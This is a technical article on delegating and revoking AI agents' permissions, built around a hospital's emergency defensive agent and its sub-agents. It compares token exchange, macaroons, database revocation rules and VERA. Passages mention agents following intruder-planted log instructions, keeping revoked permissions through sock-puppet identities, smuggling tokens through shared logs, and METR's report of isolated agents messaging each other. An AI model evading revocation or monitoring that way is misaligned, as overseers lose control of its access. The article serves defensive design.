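At two in the morning, the operator uses break-glass access to give the defensive agent its administrative rights without a second approver. The hospital can arrange three ways for this grant to end, and it ends when the first of them occurs.

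If the operator declares the emergency over at five o'clock, the identity server stops renewing the rights and signals the firewalls, the staff directory and the backup system to refuse them. It also makes the agent ineligible to activate them again.

If she forgets, the identity server's clock ends the grant at six.

If the intruder is still active as six approaches, it would be better for someone other than the operator, such as the on-call security manager, to decide whether to renew the rights. The operator made the original grant under pressure and has been working on the incident for four hours. If the manager refuses or can't be reached, the rights lapse while the attack continues, so the hospital needs a deputy and should contact both well before six.

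The agent can recommend an extension but must not be able to approve one. It can give up rights it no longer needs, as in an ordinary just-in-time grant, but doing so should alert the operator, because an intruder who misled the agent might persuade it to stop defending the network.

The review should have a named reviewer and a deadline, given how many Australian organisations had no schedule for theirs. The reviewer compares the agent's actions with the reason for the grant and also goes through the changes that remain in place:

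| Change during the grant | Decision after it ends |
|---|---|
| Blocked network addresses | Keep the intruder's; unblock any that clinics or suppliers need |
| Locked staff accounts | Unlock each one after confirming its owner and resetting the password |
| Servers restored from backup | Recover legitimate work saved after the backup |
| Altered access lists | Restore the earlier entries, unless the intruder had added them |

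Credentials that the agent created during the grant and the account lockouts it scheduled for seven o'clock also need separate cancellation.

These decisions are much easier if the agent records the previous setting before each change. The hospital could also give some changes their own expiry time, so that a blocked address becomes reachable again after two days unless somebody extends the block. That time shouldn't be the same as the grant's, because if every block disappeared when the operator ended the grant at five o'clock, the intruder could get back into the network right away.

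## How agents pass permissions on

When the operator ends the defensive agent's emergency grant at five o'clock, its twelve sub-agents may still hold permissions that it gave them. Whether they lose these too depends on how the agent passed them on. It could have exchanged its token at the identity server for new ones, narrowed the token itself without telling the server, or used its administrative rights to create new accounts and keys. (If the agent had held only a forwarder, the operator's switch would cover every copy.)

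### Exchanging a token at the issuer

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines the standard way to trade one token for another. The agent sends the issuer its own token and can specify which service the new token is for and what scope it should have. It can also send a second token that identifies the program that will use the new one. If the issuer approves the request, it returns the new token. In one example, a web server receives a user's token and trades it for one that works at a single backend service for one minute.

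The new token may name both the defensive agent and the sub-agent, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. If it names only the defensive agent, which they call impersonation, a firewall can't distinguish the two agents, so the operator can't tell from the firewall's log which one blocked an address.

The issuer takes part in every exchange, so it could record which token came from which, but the standard doesn't require it to. Jones and colleagues write that an exchange creates no "tight linkage" between the old token and the new one. The old token normally stays valid, and renewing it isn't expected to extend the new one. They accept that revoking the old token should sometimes revoke the new one too, but leave this to each implementation. An operator who revokes the agent's token may therefore have cancelled only one token out of thirteen, so she needs to know before an emergency whether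 her identity server revokes the others too.

An exchange doesn't usually produce a refresh token. The standard allows one where the holder needs access after the original credential is no longer valid, for example because the user has gone offline. The new permission can then outlast the old one for as long as the issuer keeps renewing it.

Token exchanges between organisations add a second issuer. Suppose a hospital's sub-agent has to fetch backups from an outside supplier. *Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes an OAuth specification for such exchanges, approved for publication in 2026. An agent trades a token from one organisation for a signed statement that another organisation accepts. The hospital knows that its identity server issued the statement, but the supplier controls the access that follows, so the hospital would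 have to ask the supplier to end it.

### How 15 minutes can become an hour

Suppose the identity server starts a fresh 15-minute term at every exchange. The defensive agent's token runs from 02:00 to 02:15. Just before it expires, the agent exchanges it for a sub-agent's token that lasts until 02:30. The sub-agent does the same just before 02:30, and the next holder just before 02:45, so the last token expires at 03:00. Three exchanges have stretched 15 minutes to 60. With a term of $L$, $n$ exchanges in a row can keep the permission alive for

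$$(n+1)L$$

A single agent can also extend its access indefinitely, without a refresh token, if the issuer lets it exchange its token for a new one issued to itself.

The issuer can prevent this by never letting a child token outlive its parent. For a child created at time $t$, the expiry time is then

$$e_{child} = \min(t + L,\; e_{parent})$$

An exchange at 02:10 now gives the sub-agent a token that lasts five minutes instead of 15, and every later token in the chain also expires by 02:15. The limit for the whole chain stays at 15 minutes, however many exchanges there are.

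Under this rule, a sub-agent that starts at 02:13 gets only two minutes, so the agent should renew its own token before it delegates. Renewing the parent's token doesn't extend the tokens that sub-agents already hold, so each sub-agent also needs a new one. If they are all still running when the parent's token expires, the issuer receives twelve requests at about the same time.

### Drafts with lifetime caps, depth limits and cascades

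Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, a working document, to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author updates it. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. His own draft, from July 2026, and Yakung's *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (2026) are two of these, and neither is an IETF standard. The first version of Yakung's draft reached its expiry date on 27 September 2026.

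In ACAP, the issuer creates every child credential. It checks that the child's scope lies within the parent's, applies the lifetime cap described above, and refuses to go more than ten levels below the first credential. Each credential also lists the identifiers of all its ancestors. Revocation uses this list to cascade, which means that it also removes the permissions passed on from the revoked one. In simplified form:

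```
revoke(X):
    for each credential in the issuer's records:
        if its ID is X, or X is among its ancestors:
            add its ID to the revocation list
```

In *Delegation technologies*, a mailing-list discussion among capability researchers, Karp (2026) explains that revoking a permission must also revoke every permission delegated from it. Otherwise, an agent could pass its permission to a "sock puppet", a second identity that it controls, and keep using the permission through that identity after its own was revoked. He adds that systems can store the chain of delegations in the credential itself or in a table at the service that handles exchanges.

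A verifier that checks only a child permission's expiry time will accept the child until then, even if its parent has been revoked. Yakung is therefore wrong to claim that the lifetime cap makes revoking a parent "effectively" expire its descendants even without a revocation list lookup. The cap limits how long a child missed during revocation stays valid, but only the cascade ends it early.

The cascade has a gap too, because an ACAP verifier looks up only the credential's own identifier and so will accept any child that the cascade missed. The draft's checks for ordinary delegation cover the parent's signature, algorithm and expiry, but not its revocation status. An issuer that performed only these checks could create a child after the cascade had run. The issuer should check the revocation list before each delegation. Verifiers could also look up every identifier in the credential's list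 of ancestors, at most eleven in all.

Sweeney's protocol avoids some of this by having agents present short-lived tokens to a central server, which acts as a broker. He recommends that tokens last 15 minutes and allows at most an hour. When a user revokes a delegation, the server must invalidate its token within one second and all tokens descended from it within five. These deadlines are draft requirements, not measurements, but they look achievable because one server both keeps the records and checks the tokens. Sweeney also plans a version in which services accept tokens directly, and meeting the deadlines would then depend on those services too.

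The draft has no explicit rule that a sub-agent's permissions may not outlast its parent's. It does require them to be a strict subset of the parent's, and permissions can include an expiry time, so a server could use the subset check to enforce this limit. But checking each sub-agent separately doesn't limit what they can do together. One of Sweeney's examples allows ten calls. If an agent with that permission gave nine calls to each of twelve sub-agents, each would pass the check, but their allowances would total 108 calls. The draft doesn't specify whether the sub-agents' calls count towards the parent's ten.

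Sweeney advises a maximum depth of five, because cascades can grow exponentially. If every agent creates $b$ children and the chain can go $d$ levels below the first agent, the number of descendants is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{d} b^k$$

If each permission has two children, the original permission has 62 descendants at Sweeney's limit of five levels and 2,046 at Yakung's limit of ten. With twelve children each, as in the hospital's first level, five levels produce 271,452 descendants. An issuer that wants manageable cascades should therefore limit the number of children as well as the depth.

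A cascade also needs an accurate record of the chain. Sweeney describes a flaw in token exchange that was reported to the OAuth working group in February 2026. The standard lets an issuer accept two tokens from unrelated delegations and sign a new token that records a chain that never existed. Revocation could follow this false chain and miss the real one. In Sweeney's protocol, the server signs a receipt for each delegation, and the receipt names both tokens and both agents so that a mismatch is visible. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (2026), another draft, standardises how tokens record who is acting for whom, but leaves each deployment to decide who may act for another.

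### Narrowing a token offline

An agent can also narrow some tokens without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, which researchers at Google introduced in 2014, make this possible with a chain of keyed hashes. The issuer has a secret key $K$ and gives the token an identifier $id$. Each restriction $c_i$ produces a new value from the previous one:

$$\sigma_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad \sigma_i = \mathrm{HMAC}(\sigma_{i-1}, c_i)$$

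HMAC is a hash function that takes a key as well as a message. Suppose the hospital issues a macaroon with the restriction "before 02:15" as $c_1$. The defensive agent receives $id$, $c_1$ and $\sigma_1$. To make a token for a sub-agent, it adds "block addresses only" as $c_2$, computes $\sigma_2$, and passes on everything except $\sigma_1$. The sub-agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove $c_2$, because that would require $\sigma_1$, which it can't compute from $\sigma_2$. A verifier that knows $K$ recomputes the chain and checks that the request satisfies every restriction.

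The child's token still contains "before 02:15", so it expires no later than the parent's token. Unlike with token exchange, the issuer doesn't have to enforce this rule.

The issuer at first knows only about the token it created. It may learn of the sub-agents' tokens when they reach a verifier, or never. Revoking the original can still stop all of them, because each contains the original's identifier, but this works only at verifiers that can look up that identifier. In a token exchange without cascading revocation, the sub-agents' tokens can remain valid after the original is revoked.

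Cutting off one sub-agent while leaving the other eleven working is harder, since they all share the same identifier. Biscuit, a later format, helps by giving each added block of restrictions its own revocation identifier. A verifier that refuses one of these identifiers refuses that token and everything derived from it. But the agent created the block on its own machine, so the operator needs to get its identifier before she can revoke it. She could require the agent to report every token it makes, but the agent would then need a connection whenever it delegated, which removes much of the benefit of working offline. A compromised agent also might not report at all.

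Sweeney compares his protocol with a draft for macaroon-style agent tokens. His protocol involves the server in every delegation, which allows fast revocation, while the draft lets agents delegate without a server. He also mentions UCAN, another format for delegated permissions, in which notice of a revocation passes from one participant to the next, so nobody can be sure when it will reach the last verifier.

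*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, the OpenID Foundation's 2025 whitepaper, lists recursive delegation as an unsolved problem because agents that create sub-agents produce complex chains without clear ways to narrow scope. It describes existing OAuth frameworks as adequate within one trust domain, such as a single company, but says they may fall short when agents work across domains or asynchronously. Macaroons and Biscuit tokens can narrow scope, but revocation across domains remains difficult. A supplier's service that receives a token narrowed three times offline must identify which party's revocation list to check and be able to reach it.

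### Creating an independent credential

The defensive agent might use its administrative rights to create a service account so that a restore can run overnight, or to generate a new API key for the backup system. Neither is a copy or a narrower version of the agent's token. The directory issues the new account and probably logs who created it, but the identity server that issued the agent's token may have no record of it. If the operator revokes that token, the agent can't create more accounts, but the ones it has already created keep working.

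Directories usually treat creating an account as an ordinary operation, and they keep no lasting link between the account and the permission that allowed it. When an administrator leaves a hospital, the staff accounts she created must keep working. A cascade that removed everything she had created would lock out many of the staff.

Software can also get a new identity by registering for one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect language models to tools, let any client register with a server and receive credentials. The whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* warns that open registration produces large numbers of anonymous clients. If a sub-agent registered this way, its credential wouldn't name the defensive agent, so the operator couldn't use it to trace the sub-agent back to that agent.

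The simplest remedy is to leave the right to create credentials out of the grant, since an agent doesn't need it to block addresses or lock accounts. If the agent does need it, the directory could require every account the agent creates to expire with the grant and to carry the grant's identifier. The operator could then search for that identifier at five o'clock. The table compares the three methods:

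| How the agent passes the permission on | What the original issuer knows | What revoking the original reaches | Can the new permission last longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Each exchange, though it may not record the link | Nothing more, unless the issuer cascades | Yes, unless the issuer caps it |
| Offline narrowing | Only the first token | All derived tokens, at verifiers that look up the first token's identifier | No |
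| Independent credential | Possibly nothing | Nothing more | Yes, unless the system that creates it sets a limit |

### Can an owner forbid re-delegation?

The hospital could forbid the agent to pass on its permissions. The hospital's identity server could refuse all token exchanges and tie each token to a private key, so that a copied token is useless without the key. Sweeney's protocol ties tokens to keys this way. But the agent could still act on another agent's behalf.

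Miller and Shapiro give the example of a password file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice reads the file and sends Bob the text, he gets its contents without any change to his permissions. Similarly, a defensive agent that may lock accounts can lock one when an agent without that permission sends it a name. Rules about tokens cannot prevent this, because the agents don't pass a token between them.

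A ban on delegation still has some value. An agent that acts for others has to keep running and keep its own permission, so the operator can end its help by revoking that permission. A copied token or a new account would be harder to shut off. But the logs show only the agent that made the request, not the agent it was acting for, so a hospital that forbids all delegation may get delegation it can't see. In most cases, it seems better to let agents pass on narrow permissions through the issuer, with a record of each.

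The owner can also limit which programs an agent can reach, which is called confinement. In an object-capability system, program A can send something to program B only if A already has a reference to B. If no path connects them, neither can create one. Wallach and three co-authors argued that any two programs able to exchange references can share their permissions, and that a simple capability system might therefore be impossible to trust. Miller and colleagues agree about programs that can communicate, but reply that an owner can stop them from communicating.

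Miller and Shapiro give the example of Cassie, who wants to use a calculator program written by Max but doesn't trust him with her financial data. Max gives her only the code. Cassie starts the program herself and chooses every reference it receives, so it has no way to contact Max. If he had offered her a calculator already running on his website, she couldn't have known what else it was connected to. Miller and Shapiro limit their claim to the communication channels that the system officially provides, leaving aside covert channels, in which programs signal through side effects such as timing.

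The hospital could start each sub-agent in a new environment that connects it only to the tool it needs. It couldn't do this with an agent that a supplier hosts, which is in the same position as Max's website. Confinement is also harder with bearer tokens than with references. Cassie links two untrusted programs with a one-way channel that carries only whole numbers, which is safe in her system because a number gives no access to anything. But a program can encode a bearer token as numbers and send it through the same channel. Sub-agents that share a log or a page of notes can exchange tokens even more easily. To prevent this, the hospital would have to control all the data that passes between the sub-agents or use a broker so that they never hold the tokens.

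Developers who intend to isolate agents may not succeed. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated agents had sent each other unsanctioned messages. Complete isolation would also make the hospital's agents less useful, because the sub-agent restoring servers needs information about which ones the intruder has reached.

### Restricting an agent before revoking its permission

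Suppose monitoring software reports at three o'clock that the defensive agent may have followed instructions the intruder planted in a log. The sub-agents' tokens are still valid, and the operator hasn't decided whether to revoke anything. *Agent-ZTA* deals with this interval. It separates the most that an agent may do under its delegation, $D$, from what it may do at a given moment, $E(t)$. In simplified form:

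$$E(t) = D \cap C(t) \cap K(t)$$

$C(t)$ is the set of operations currently allowed for that branch of the work. $K(t)$ is the set that policy allows, given the reported condition of the agent and of the relevant agents above it. The intersection can be smaller than $D$ but never larger. A separate enforcement point in front of each tool applies the result.

In the paper's example, a user delegates to agent A, A to B, and B to C, which may read and write a resource. When a monitor reports that A's condition has deteriorated, the policy stops C from writing but still lets it read, without changing C's credential. Restrictions can also pass up the chain. If C reads malicious content, the policy can restrict the parts of A's and B's work that depend on C, while their other work continues. In the most restrictive setting, which the paper calls jail mode, an affected branch keeps only a short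 list of operations, or none.

Karp wrote in February 2026 that he couldn't think of a system that narrows a capability after granting it, and that this is why revocation needs its own mechanism. *Agent-ZTA* gets a similar effect without changing the credential, by narrowing what the enforcement point accepts. Unlike revocation in ACAP, this change can be reversed. At the hospital, the policy could stop account lockouts immediately and let the backups continue while the operator investigates. If the report was a false alarm, the sub-agents could carry on without new tokens.

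The paper supports the design with worked examples and gives no measurements of how quickly it works or how often it restricts agents unnecessarily. The design assumes another system detects the problem and every protected operation goes through the enforcement point. By default, it denies access when required information about an agent's condition is missing or out of date, so disabling the monitoring could stop the hospital's agents.

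*Agent-ZTA* also relies on trusted records of who delegated to whom. If the defensive agent created a service account at half past two and those records don't link the account to the agent, the three o'clock warning won't restrict what the account can do.

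## Which permissions fall when one grant is withdrawn

An agent can hold the same permission from two sources, and one of them may later withdraw it. Suppose one of the hospital's sub-agents, the restore agent, is rebuilding the pharmacy server:

- At 02:10, the defensive agent gives the restore agent the right to write to that server.
- At 02:25, the restore agent passes the right on to a helper that rebuilds the prescription database.
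- At 02:40, the pharmacy's own maintenance agent, which doesn't depend on the defensive agent, gives the restore agent the same right.
- At 05:00, the defensive agent withdraws its grant.

The restore agent still has the pharmacy's permission, so it seems reasonable to let it continue. The helper is a harder case, because at 02:25 the only permission the restore agent could pass on came from the defensive agent. A cascade that removes everything below the withdrawn grant would stop both. Database researchers began working on this problem in the 1970s, and the rules they proposed give different results for the helper.

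### Replaying the history without the grant

*An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes the design of permissions for System R, a database system that IBM was developing. The user who creates a table can grant other users the right to read it, insert rows or delete rows, and can allow them to grant these rights to others. After a grant is revoked, the permissions must be the same as if it had never been made.

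At the hospital, this rule means treating the 02:10 grant as if it had never been made. The restore agent then has nothing to pass on at 02:25, so the helper gets nothing. The restore agent still gets the right from the pharmacy at 02:40. At five o'clock, therefore, the restore agent keeps the right and the helper loses it.

System R doesn't need to replay the whole history, because it stores the time of every grant. In Griffiths and Wade's example, A, B and C each give X some rights over a table of employees, and X gives Y three rights at time 25. A zero means that the grant doesn't include that right:

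| Holder | Granted by | Read | Insert | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| X | B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Y | X | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| X | C | 30 | 0 | 30 |

At time 35, B revokes everything it granted to X. The system removes B's row and then compares X's grants to Y with X's remaining sources, one right at a time. A gave X the read and insert rights at time 15, before X passed them to Y, so Y keeps both. X's only remaining source for the delete right is C's grant at time 30, which came after X passed that right to Y, so Y loses it and X keeps it.

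For a single right, the algorithm is roughly:

```
revoke(grantor, holder):
    delete the grantor's grant to the holder
    m = time of the holder's earliest remaining source
        that allows it to pass the right on
        (or the current time, if there is none)
    for each grant that the holder made before m:
        revoke(holder, that recipient)
```

Revocation makes System R's permission records larger because the system must store who made each grant to identify which grants to remove. It needs up to two rows for each combination of user, table and grantor, one for rights the user can pass on and one for rights the user can't. Without revocation, it would need at most two rows for each user and table.

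### Cycles and repeated grants

When grants form a circle, revocation fails under a simpler rule that lets a holder keep a right, and everything it has passed on, for as long as anyone else still grants it that right. Suppose A gives X a right at time 10, X gives it to Y at 20, and Y gives it back to X at 30. When A revokes its grant, X still has a grant from Y, and Y still has one from X. Both would keep the right, although no chain of remaining grants connects either of them to A.

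The timestamps solve this. After A's revocation, X's earliest remaining source dates from 30, so the system removes X's grant to Y, which was made at 20. Y then has no source, so the system also removes Y's grant back to X. If X had also granted the right to Z at 40, that grant would survive the first step, because Y's grant at 30 would still seem to support it. The system would remove it after removing Y's grant. Two sub-agents therefore could not keep a permission by granting it to each other.

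However, the original algorithm sometimes removed too much. If the same grantor gave the same right to the same user twice, Griffiths and Wade kept only the earlier time, so that a later revocation wouldn't remove grants the user had legitimately made in between. Suppose the restore agent repeats its grant to the helper at 02:50, ten minutes after the pharmacy gave the restore agent the right. The system ignores the repetition and keeps 02:25. At five o'clock it compares 02:25 with 02:40 and cuts the helper off. But the 02:50 grant would have been valid even if the defensive agent had never made its grant, so the helper should keep its access.

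Ronald Fagin showed in 1978 that the original mechanism could deny users rights they should have. His corrected version stores repeated grants separately, and he proved that it works as intended. With this correction, the restore agent can protect its helper's permission by granting it again after receiving the same permission from a second source.

Some later systems drop the timestamps to avoid long cascades. Lecture slides from UT Dallas describe variants in which a user's grants remain valid as long as the user has any other source for the same right, even a more recent one. The helper would then keep its access without being granted it again. Such a system has to trace each source back to the table's creator, or it would again be open to the circular grants.

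### Grants with a label

Griffiths and Wade noticed that their rule also takes some control away from the person who revokes. Suppose A gives X a right only so that X can give it to Y. If B has independently given X the same right before X passes it on, Y keeps access after A revokes the grant. A can't predict this, because A can't see who else has given X the right.

They therefore let A attach a label to the grant. X uses the same label when passing the right to Y. When A revokes the labelled grant, the system also removes Y's grant, whatever else X holds. Griffiths and Wade point out that capability systems with revocation work like this by default, because each copied capability comes from exactly one other capability.

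Tokens that derive from a single parent token behave the same way. If the helper's token came from the defensive agent's token, a cascading revocation of that token stops the helper, even though the restore agent has a second token from the pharmacy. The restore agent can use the pharmacy's token to issue the helper a new one, but the helper's work stops until then.

### Revoking without a cascade

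A cascade in System R can also delete views (stored queries that show part of a table) that depend on the revoked right. Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, considered cascades too disruptive when someone changes jobs. A promoted manager may no longer need access to her old department's data, but the staff she authorised still do. With a cascade, somebody would have to grant their rights again, and programs that relied on those rights would stop working in the meantime.

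They proposed a second kind of revocation that doesn't cascade. It removes the holder's right and transfers the grants that depended on it to the person who revoked it. In their example, A owns a table and the following grants exist:

| Time | Grant |
|---|---|
| 20 | A to B |
| 30 | A to C |
| 40 | B to D |
| 50 | D to E |
| 60 | C to D |
| 70 | D to F |
| 80 | E to G |

If B revokes D's right with a cascade, E and G lose theirs, because D had only B's grant when it gave the right to E. F keeps its right because C's grant to D came before D's grant to F. Without a cascade, all three keep their access, and the system records B as a grantor to E and F. In both cases, D keeps the right it got from C.

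The hospital's operator could use this method at five o'clock to take the emergency rights away from the defensive agent and still let its sub-agents finish their restores. She would become the grantor of the sub-agents' rights and have to revoke them later. Using this method would be a mistake if the intruder had taken over the defensive agent, because the intruder might have made some of its grants.

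Bertino and colleagues acknowledge a problem with accountability, because the records now name B as the grantor of rights that D chose to give. They suggest telling B which grants it will take over, or keeping a log of who originally made each one. The log seems necessary for agents, because a person who takes over hundreds of grants at once is unlikely to read the list.

### Three separate choices

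Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified the methods that database systems used. According to Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, the classification has three dimensions. Propagation determines whether a revocation affects the grants that the holder has made. Dominance determines whether it affects grants that the holder received from others. Resilience determines whether someone else can grant the right again afterwards. Each dimension has two options, which gives eight kinds of revocation, and each option suits a different situation:

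| Dimension | Option | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Propagation | Local: keep the holder's grants to others | An employee moves to another post |
| | Global: remove them too | A user has abused the right |
| Dominance | Weak: remove only the revoker's own grant | The emergency is over, but the pharmacy still needs the restore agent |
| | Strong: also remove grants from others who depend on the revoker | The restore agent is compromised and got the right from several of the operator's agents |
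| Resilience | Deletion: anyone entitled to do so can grant the right again | A task has finished but may recur tomorrow |
| | Negative: block the right until the revoker lifts the block | A compromised agent might ask another agent for the right |

Griffiths and Wade's ordinary revocation is global and weak, and it works by deletion. Even a strong revocation by the defensive agent wouldn't remove the pharmacy's grant, because the pharmacy doesn't depend on that agent. Cramer and Casini add a third level of dominance, at which a revocation overrides all other grantors. A hospital would probably want to reserve that power for a few people.

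A negative authorisation is a recorded denial that overrides any permission the holder has. In Bertino and colleagues' version, the system keeps the blocked permissions, and they work again when somebody lifts the denial. It therefore suits temporary suspension, much like the restrictions in *Agent-ZTA*. A suspended agent can't make new grants, but the grants it already made stay in force, so the operator has to block those recipients separately if she distrusts them too.

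The three choices interact in ways that are easy to get wrong. Cramer and Casini describe a case in which A has given a right to both B and C. B is about to give C the same right, and A is about to make a strong, global deletion of B's right. If A acts first, C is unaffected. If B acts first, C becomes one of B's recipients, so A's deletion cascades to C and removes even the right that A gave C directly. In a network of agents, it may be impossible to control which message arrives first.

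Deletion also makes mistakes hard to reverse. In another of their cases, A authorises B and also gives C the power to make strong revocations. C deletes B's right. A later finds that C isn't trustworthy and takes that power away, but B's right doesn't come back, because the system has no record of it. If the intruder tricked the defensive agent into removing the backup agent's rights, the hospital would have this problem during the attack. Cramer and Casini instead record strong revocations as negative authorisations, which can stop applying when their issuer loses the power to issue them.

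Negative authorisations can make access checks slow, however. In *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues found that Hagström and colleagues' definition could let a user in even when every chain of grants leading to that user contained someone who had blocked them. A safer definition prevents this, but it makes deciding whether a user has access NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every large case. The problem is hard when many denials interact, because members of a chain may have blocked one another as well as the user.

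Cramer and colleagues show that the check takes quadratic time if the users form a tree in which each user has one superior. If $n$ users form chains of at most $m$ grants, the time grows no faster than $n^m$. For 1,000 agents and Sweeney's recommended maximum depth of five, that bound is $10^{15}$ steps. Real cases may need far fewer steps, but a depth limit doesn't guarantee a quick answer.

### Which agents still have a path

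Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, proposed a rule for AI agents in August 2026. They represent the agents as points in a graph $G$, with an arrow from each agent that delegates a permission to the agent that receives it. The roots are the parties that verifiers trust from the start, such as the hospital's identity server. An agent has the permission if at least one path of valid arrows leads to it from a root, and $\mathrm{reach}(G)$ is the set of all such agents. If someone withdraws the delegation $e$, the agents that lose the permission are

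$$T(e,G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus \{e\})$$

When a grant $e$ is withdrawn, an agent loses a permission if it had a path of grants for that permission before the withdrawal and has none after it. A program can find these agents by searching the graph of grants twice, once with $e$ and once without it. It has to search separately for each permission, because one path may allow writing while another allows only reading.

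Under VERA, the order of the grants does not matter, so at the hospital both the restore agent and its helper keep their access through the pharmacy. The disagreement with Griffiths and Wade is partly about convenience. Under their rule, the helper would lose its access in the cascade, but the restore agent is entitled to pass on the pharmacy's right and could grant the access again. VERA avoids this interruption, but it also lets the helper continue under a permission that nobody had considered when the helper got its access. That could matter if the pharmacy gave its permission for a different purpose.

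Liu and colleagues use two small graphs to show how common methods of revocation go wrong. In both, somebody withdraws A's delegation to C:

```
Graph 1                      Graph 2
root -> A -> C -> D          root -> A -> C -> D
root -> B -> C               (D belongs to another organisation)
```

In the first graph, C still has a path through B, so no agent should lose the permission. A tree cascade, which removes C and everything below it, wrongly revokes the permission for both C and D. In the second graph, C and D should both lose the permission. A cascade that covers only A's organisation removes C but misses D. If C is the hospital's sub-agent and D is a backup supplier's agent, D would keep its access to the hospital's backups.

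(Deochake's heartbeat scheme ties each credential to one parent, so an agent like C would need a separate credential for A and for B.)

### Withdrawing two grants at once

In the first graph, suppose that A and B both withdraw their delegations to C. If a system calculates the effect of each withdrawal on the original graph, it finds that A's withdrawal removes nobody, because B's path remains, and that B's removes nobody, because A's path remains. Merging these two answers also removes nobody. In fact C and D have both lost their last path. The system has to remove all the withdrawn arrows $R$ together and then compare:

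$$T(R,G) = \mathrm{reach}(G) \setminus \mathrm{reach}(G \setminus R)$$

Processing the withdrawals one after the other also works if the system updates the graph in between. Revocation can go wrong when two servers process withdrawals at the same time from the same outdated copy of the graph. This is most likely in an emergency, when an operator revokes many grants within seconds.

Liu and colleagues tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on randomly generated graphs, choosing delegations that led to the same agent. In about 21% of cases, merging the separate answers for each withdrawal left at least one agent with access it should have lost. This method usually missed only a few agents and never more than five. Liu and colleagues present this as a flaw for designers to avoid, not as an estimate of how often it happens in practice.

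### The LangGraph replay

Liu and colleagues used LangGraph, a software framework for building workflows out of several agents, to run 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. They recorded the delegations in the resulting 500 traces. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had more than one parent. In eight, agents from different deployers (the parties that run them) shared an agent.

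They then replayed the traces and withdrew delegations one at a time. In 320 cases, the agent that lost the delegation had another parent. VERA let that agent continue every time, while the tree cascade cut it off. Across all 1,960 withdrawals, the tree cascade removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and the cascade within one domain did so in 49.0%. The cascade within one domain also missed agents in all 880 cases where the withdrawal should have affected another domain.

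VERA gets a perfect score because the test uses VERA's own formula to define which agents are the right ones. The useful result is how often the other methods differ from VERA. However, Liu and colleagues chose the workflows used to measure this, and repeating a workflow gave the same delegations each time, so the 320 cases probably represent only 16 different ones.

The paper also examines 47 graphs extracted from the code of 28 third-party LangGraph applications. Of these graphs, 31 contain a step with more than one parent. The graphs show the order in which steps run, which isn't necessarily how permissions pass between agents. They suggest that shared agents are common, but not that a tree cascade would often go wrong in real deployments.

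### Checking the answer without the whole graph

A supplier that receives a revocation from the hospital may not want to take the hospital's word for who has lost access. It could repeat the calculation itself if it had the complete graph, but the hospital may not want to disclose that. VERA instead provides a proof with three parts:

1. For each agent that keeps the permission, the proof contains one intact path of signed delegations from a root.
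2. For each agent that loses it, the proof contains a signed list of every delegation the agent has accepted. All those still valid must come from other agents that have lost the permission.
3. A signed roster names every agent that had the permission before, and each must appear in exactly one of the two groups.

The signed lists prevent the hospital from hiding a surviving delegation to make an agent look cut off, and the roster prevents it from leaving an agent out altogether. In Liu and colleagues' tests with 2,000 agents, finding the affected agents took about 2 milliseconds, but checking the proof's signatures took 464 milliseconds. The proof was about 69% of the size of the full graph, so it reduces disclosure only modestly. A verifier needs to check the proof only when a revocation arrives, not at every request.

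VERA assumes that one surviving path is enough to preserve a permission. If the hospital requires both the operator and the security manager to approve the deletion of backups, the right should end as soon as either withdraws approval, but VERA's formula would preserve it. The formula also doesn't suit a compromised agent. If the intruder has taken over the restore agent, the operator needs to remove all its permissions, including those from the pharmacy. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking the whole agent is appropriate then.

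The proof covers only the revocations the verifier has already received. VERA leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so a supplier that has missed one can calculate correctly and still get an out-of-date answer. VERA also does not deal with work already in progress, which Zhu and Wang treat as a separate problem.

### Why a list of current permissions isn't enough

All these rules depend on records of who granted what to whom. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows what goes wrong if a system keeps only a list of who has access now. If an organisation gives a right to agent 1, which gives it to agent 2, then agent 2 should lose access when the organisation revokes agent 1's right. If the organisation has also given the right to agent 2 directly, agent 2 should keep it. The list of current permissions is the same in both cases, so a system with only that list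 can't determine whether to remove agent 2's access.

The number of histories that look alike grows very quickly. Take a chain in which the organisation authorises agent 1, agent 1 authorises agent 2, and agent 2 authorises agent 3. Three shortcuts are possible: from the organisation to agent 2, from the organisation to agent 3, and from agent 1 to agent 3. Adding any combination of them changes nobody's current access, so eight different histories produce the same list. Yet each shortcut can decide whether an agent keeps its access after some later revocation. With $N$ agents, the number of such histories is at least

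$$2^{N(N-1)/2}$$

A system that makes no mistakes has to distinguish all of them. For the defensive agent and its twelve sub-agents, this means tracking 78 possible shortcuts.

The records take up little space. If nobody could revoke anything, a system with 1,000 agents would need about 1,000 bits per right, one for each agent. With revocation, it may need about a million bits per right, or 125 kilobytes. Allowing each agent only one grantor per right would reduce this considerably, but the restore agent then couldn't hold permission from both the pharmacy and the defensive agent. A hospital would hardly gain enough from the saved space to justify that restriction. It is less likely to lose the history for lack of space than because an administrator keeps only current access lists or another organisation holds part of the records.

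Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could keep these records themselves. Two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, received events in groups of eight, updated a memory of at most 1,024 tokens, and then decided whether an agent still had access after one more revocation. The questions came in pairs with opposite correct answers, and a pair counted only if the model got both right. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right using its own memory and 94 using an exact record of the grants. Gemma got 61 right using its own memory and 88 using the exact record.

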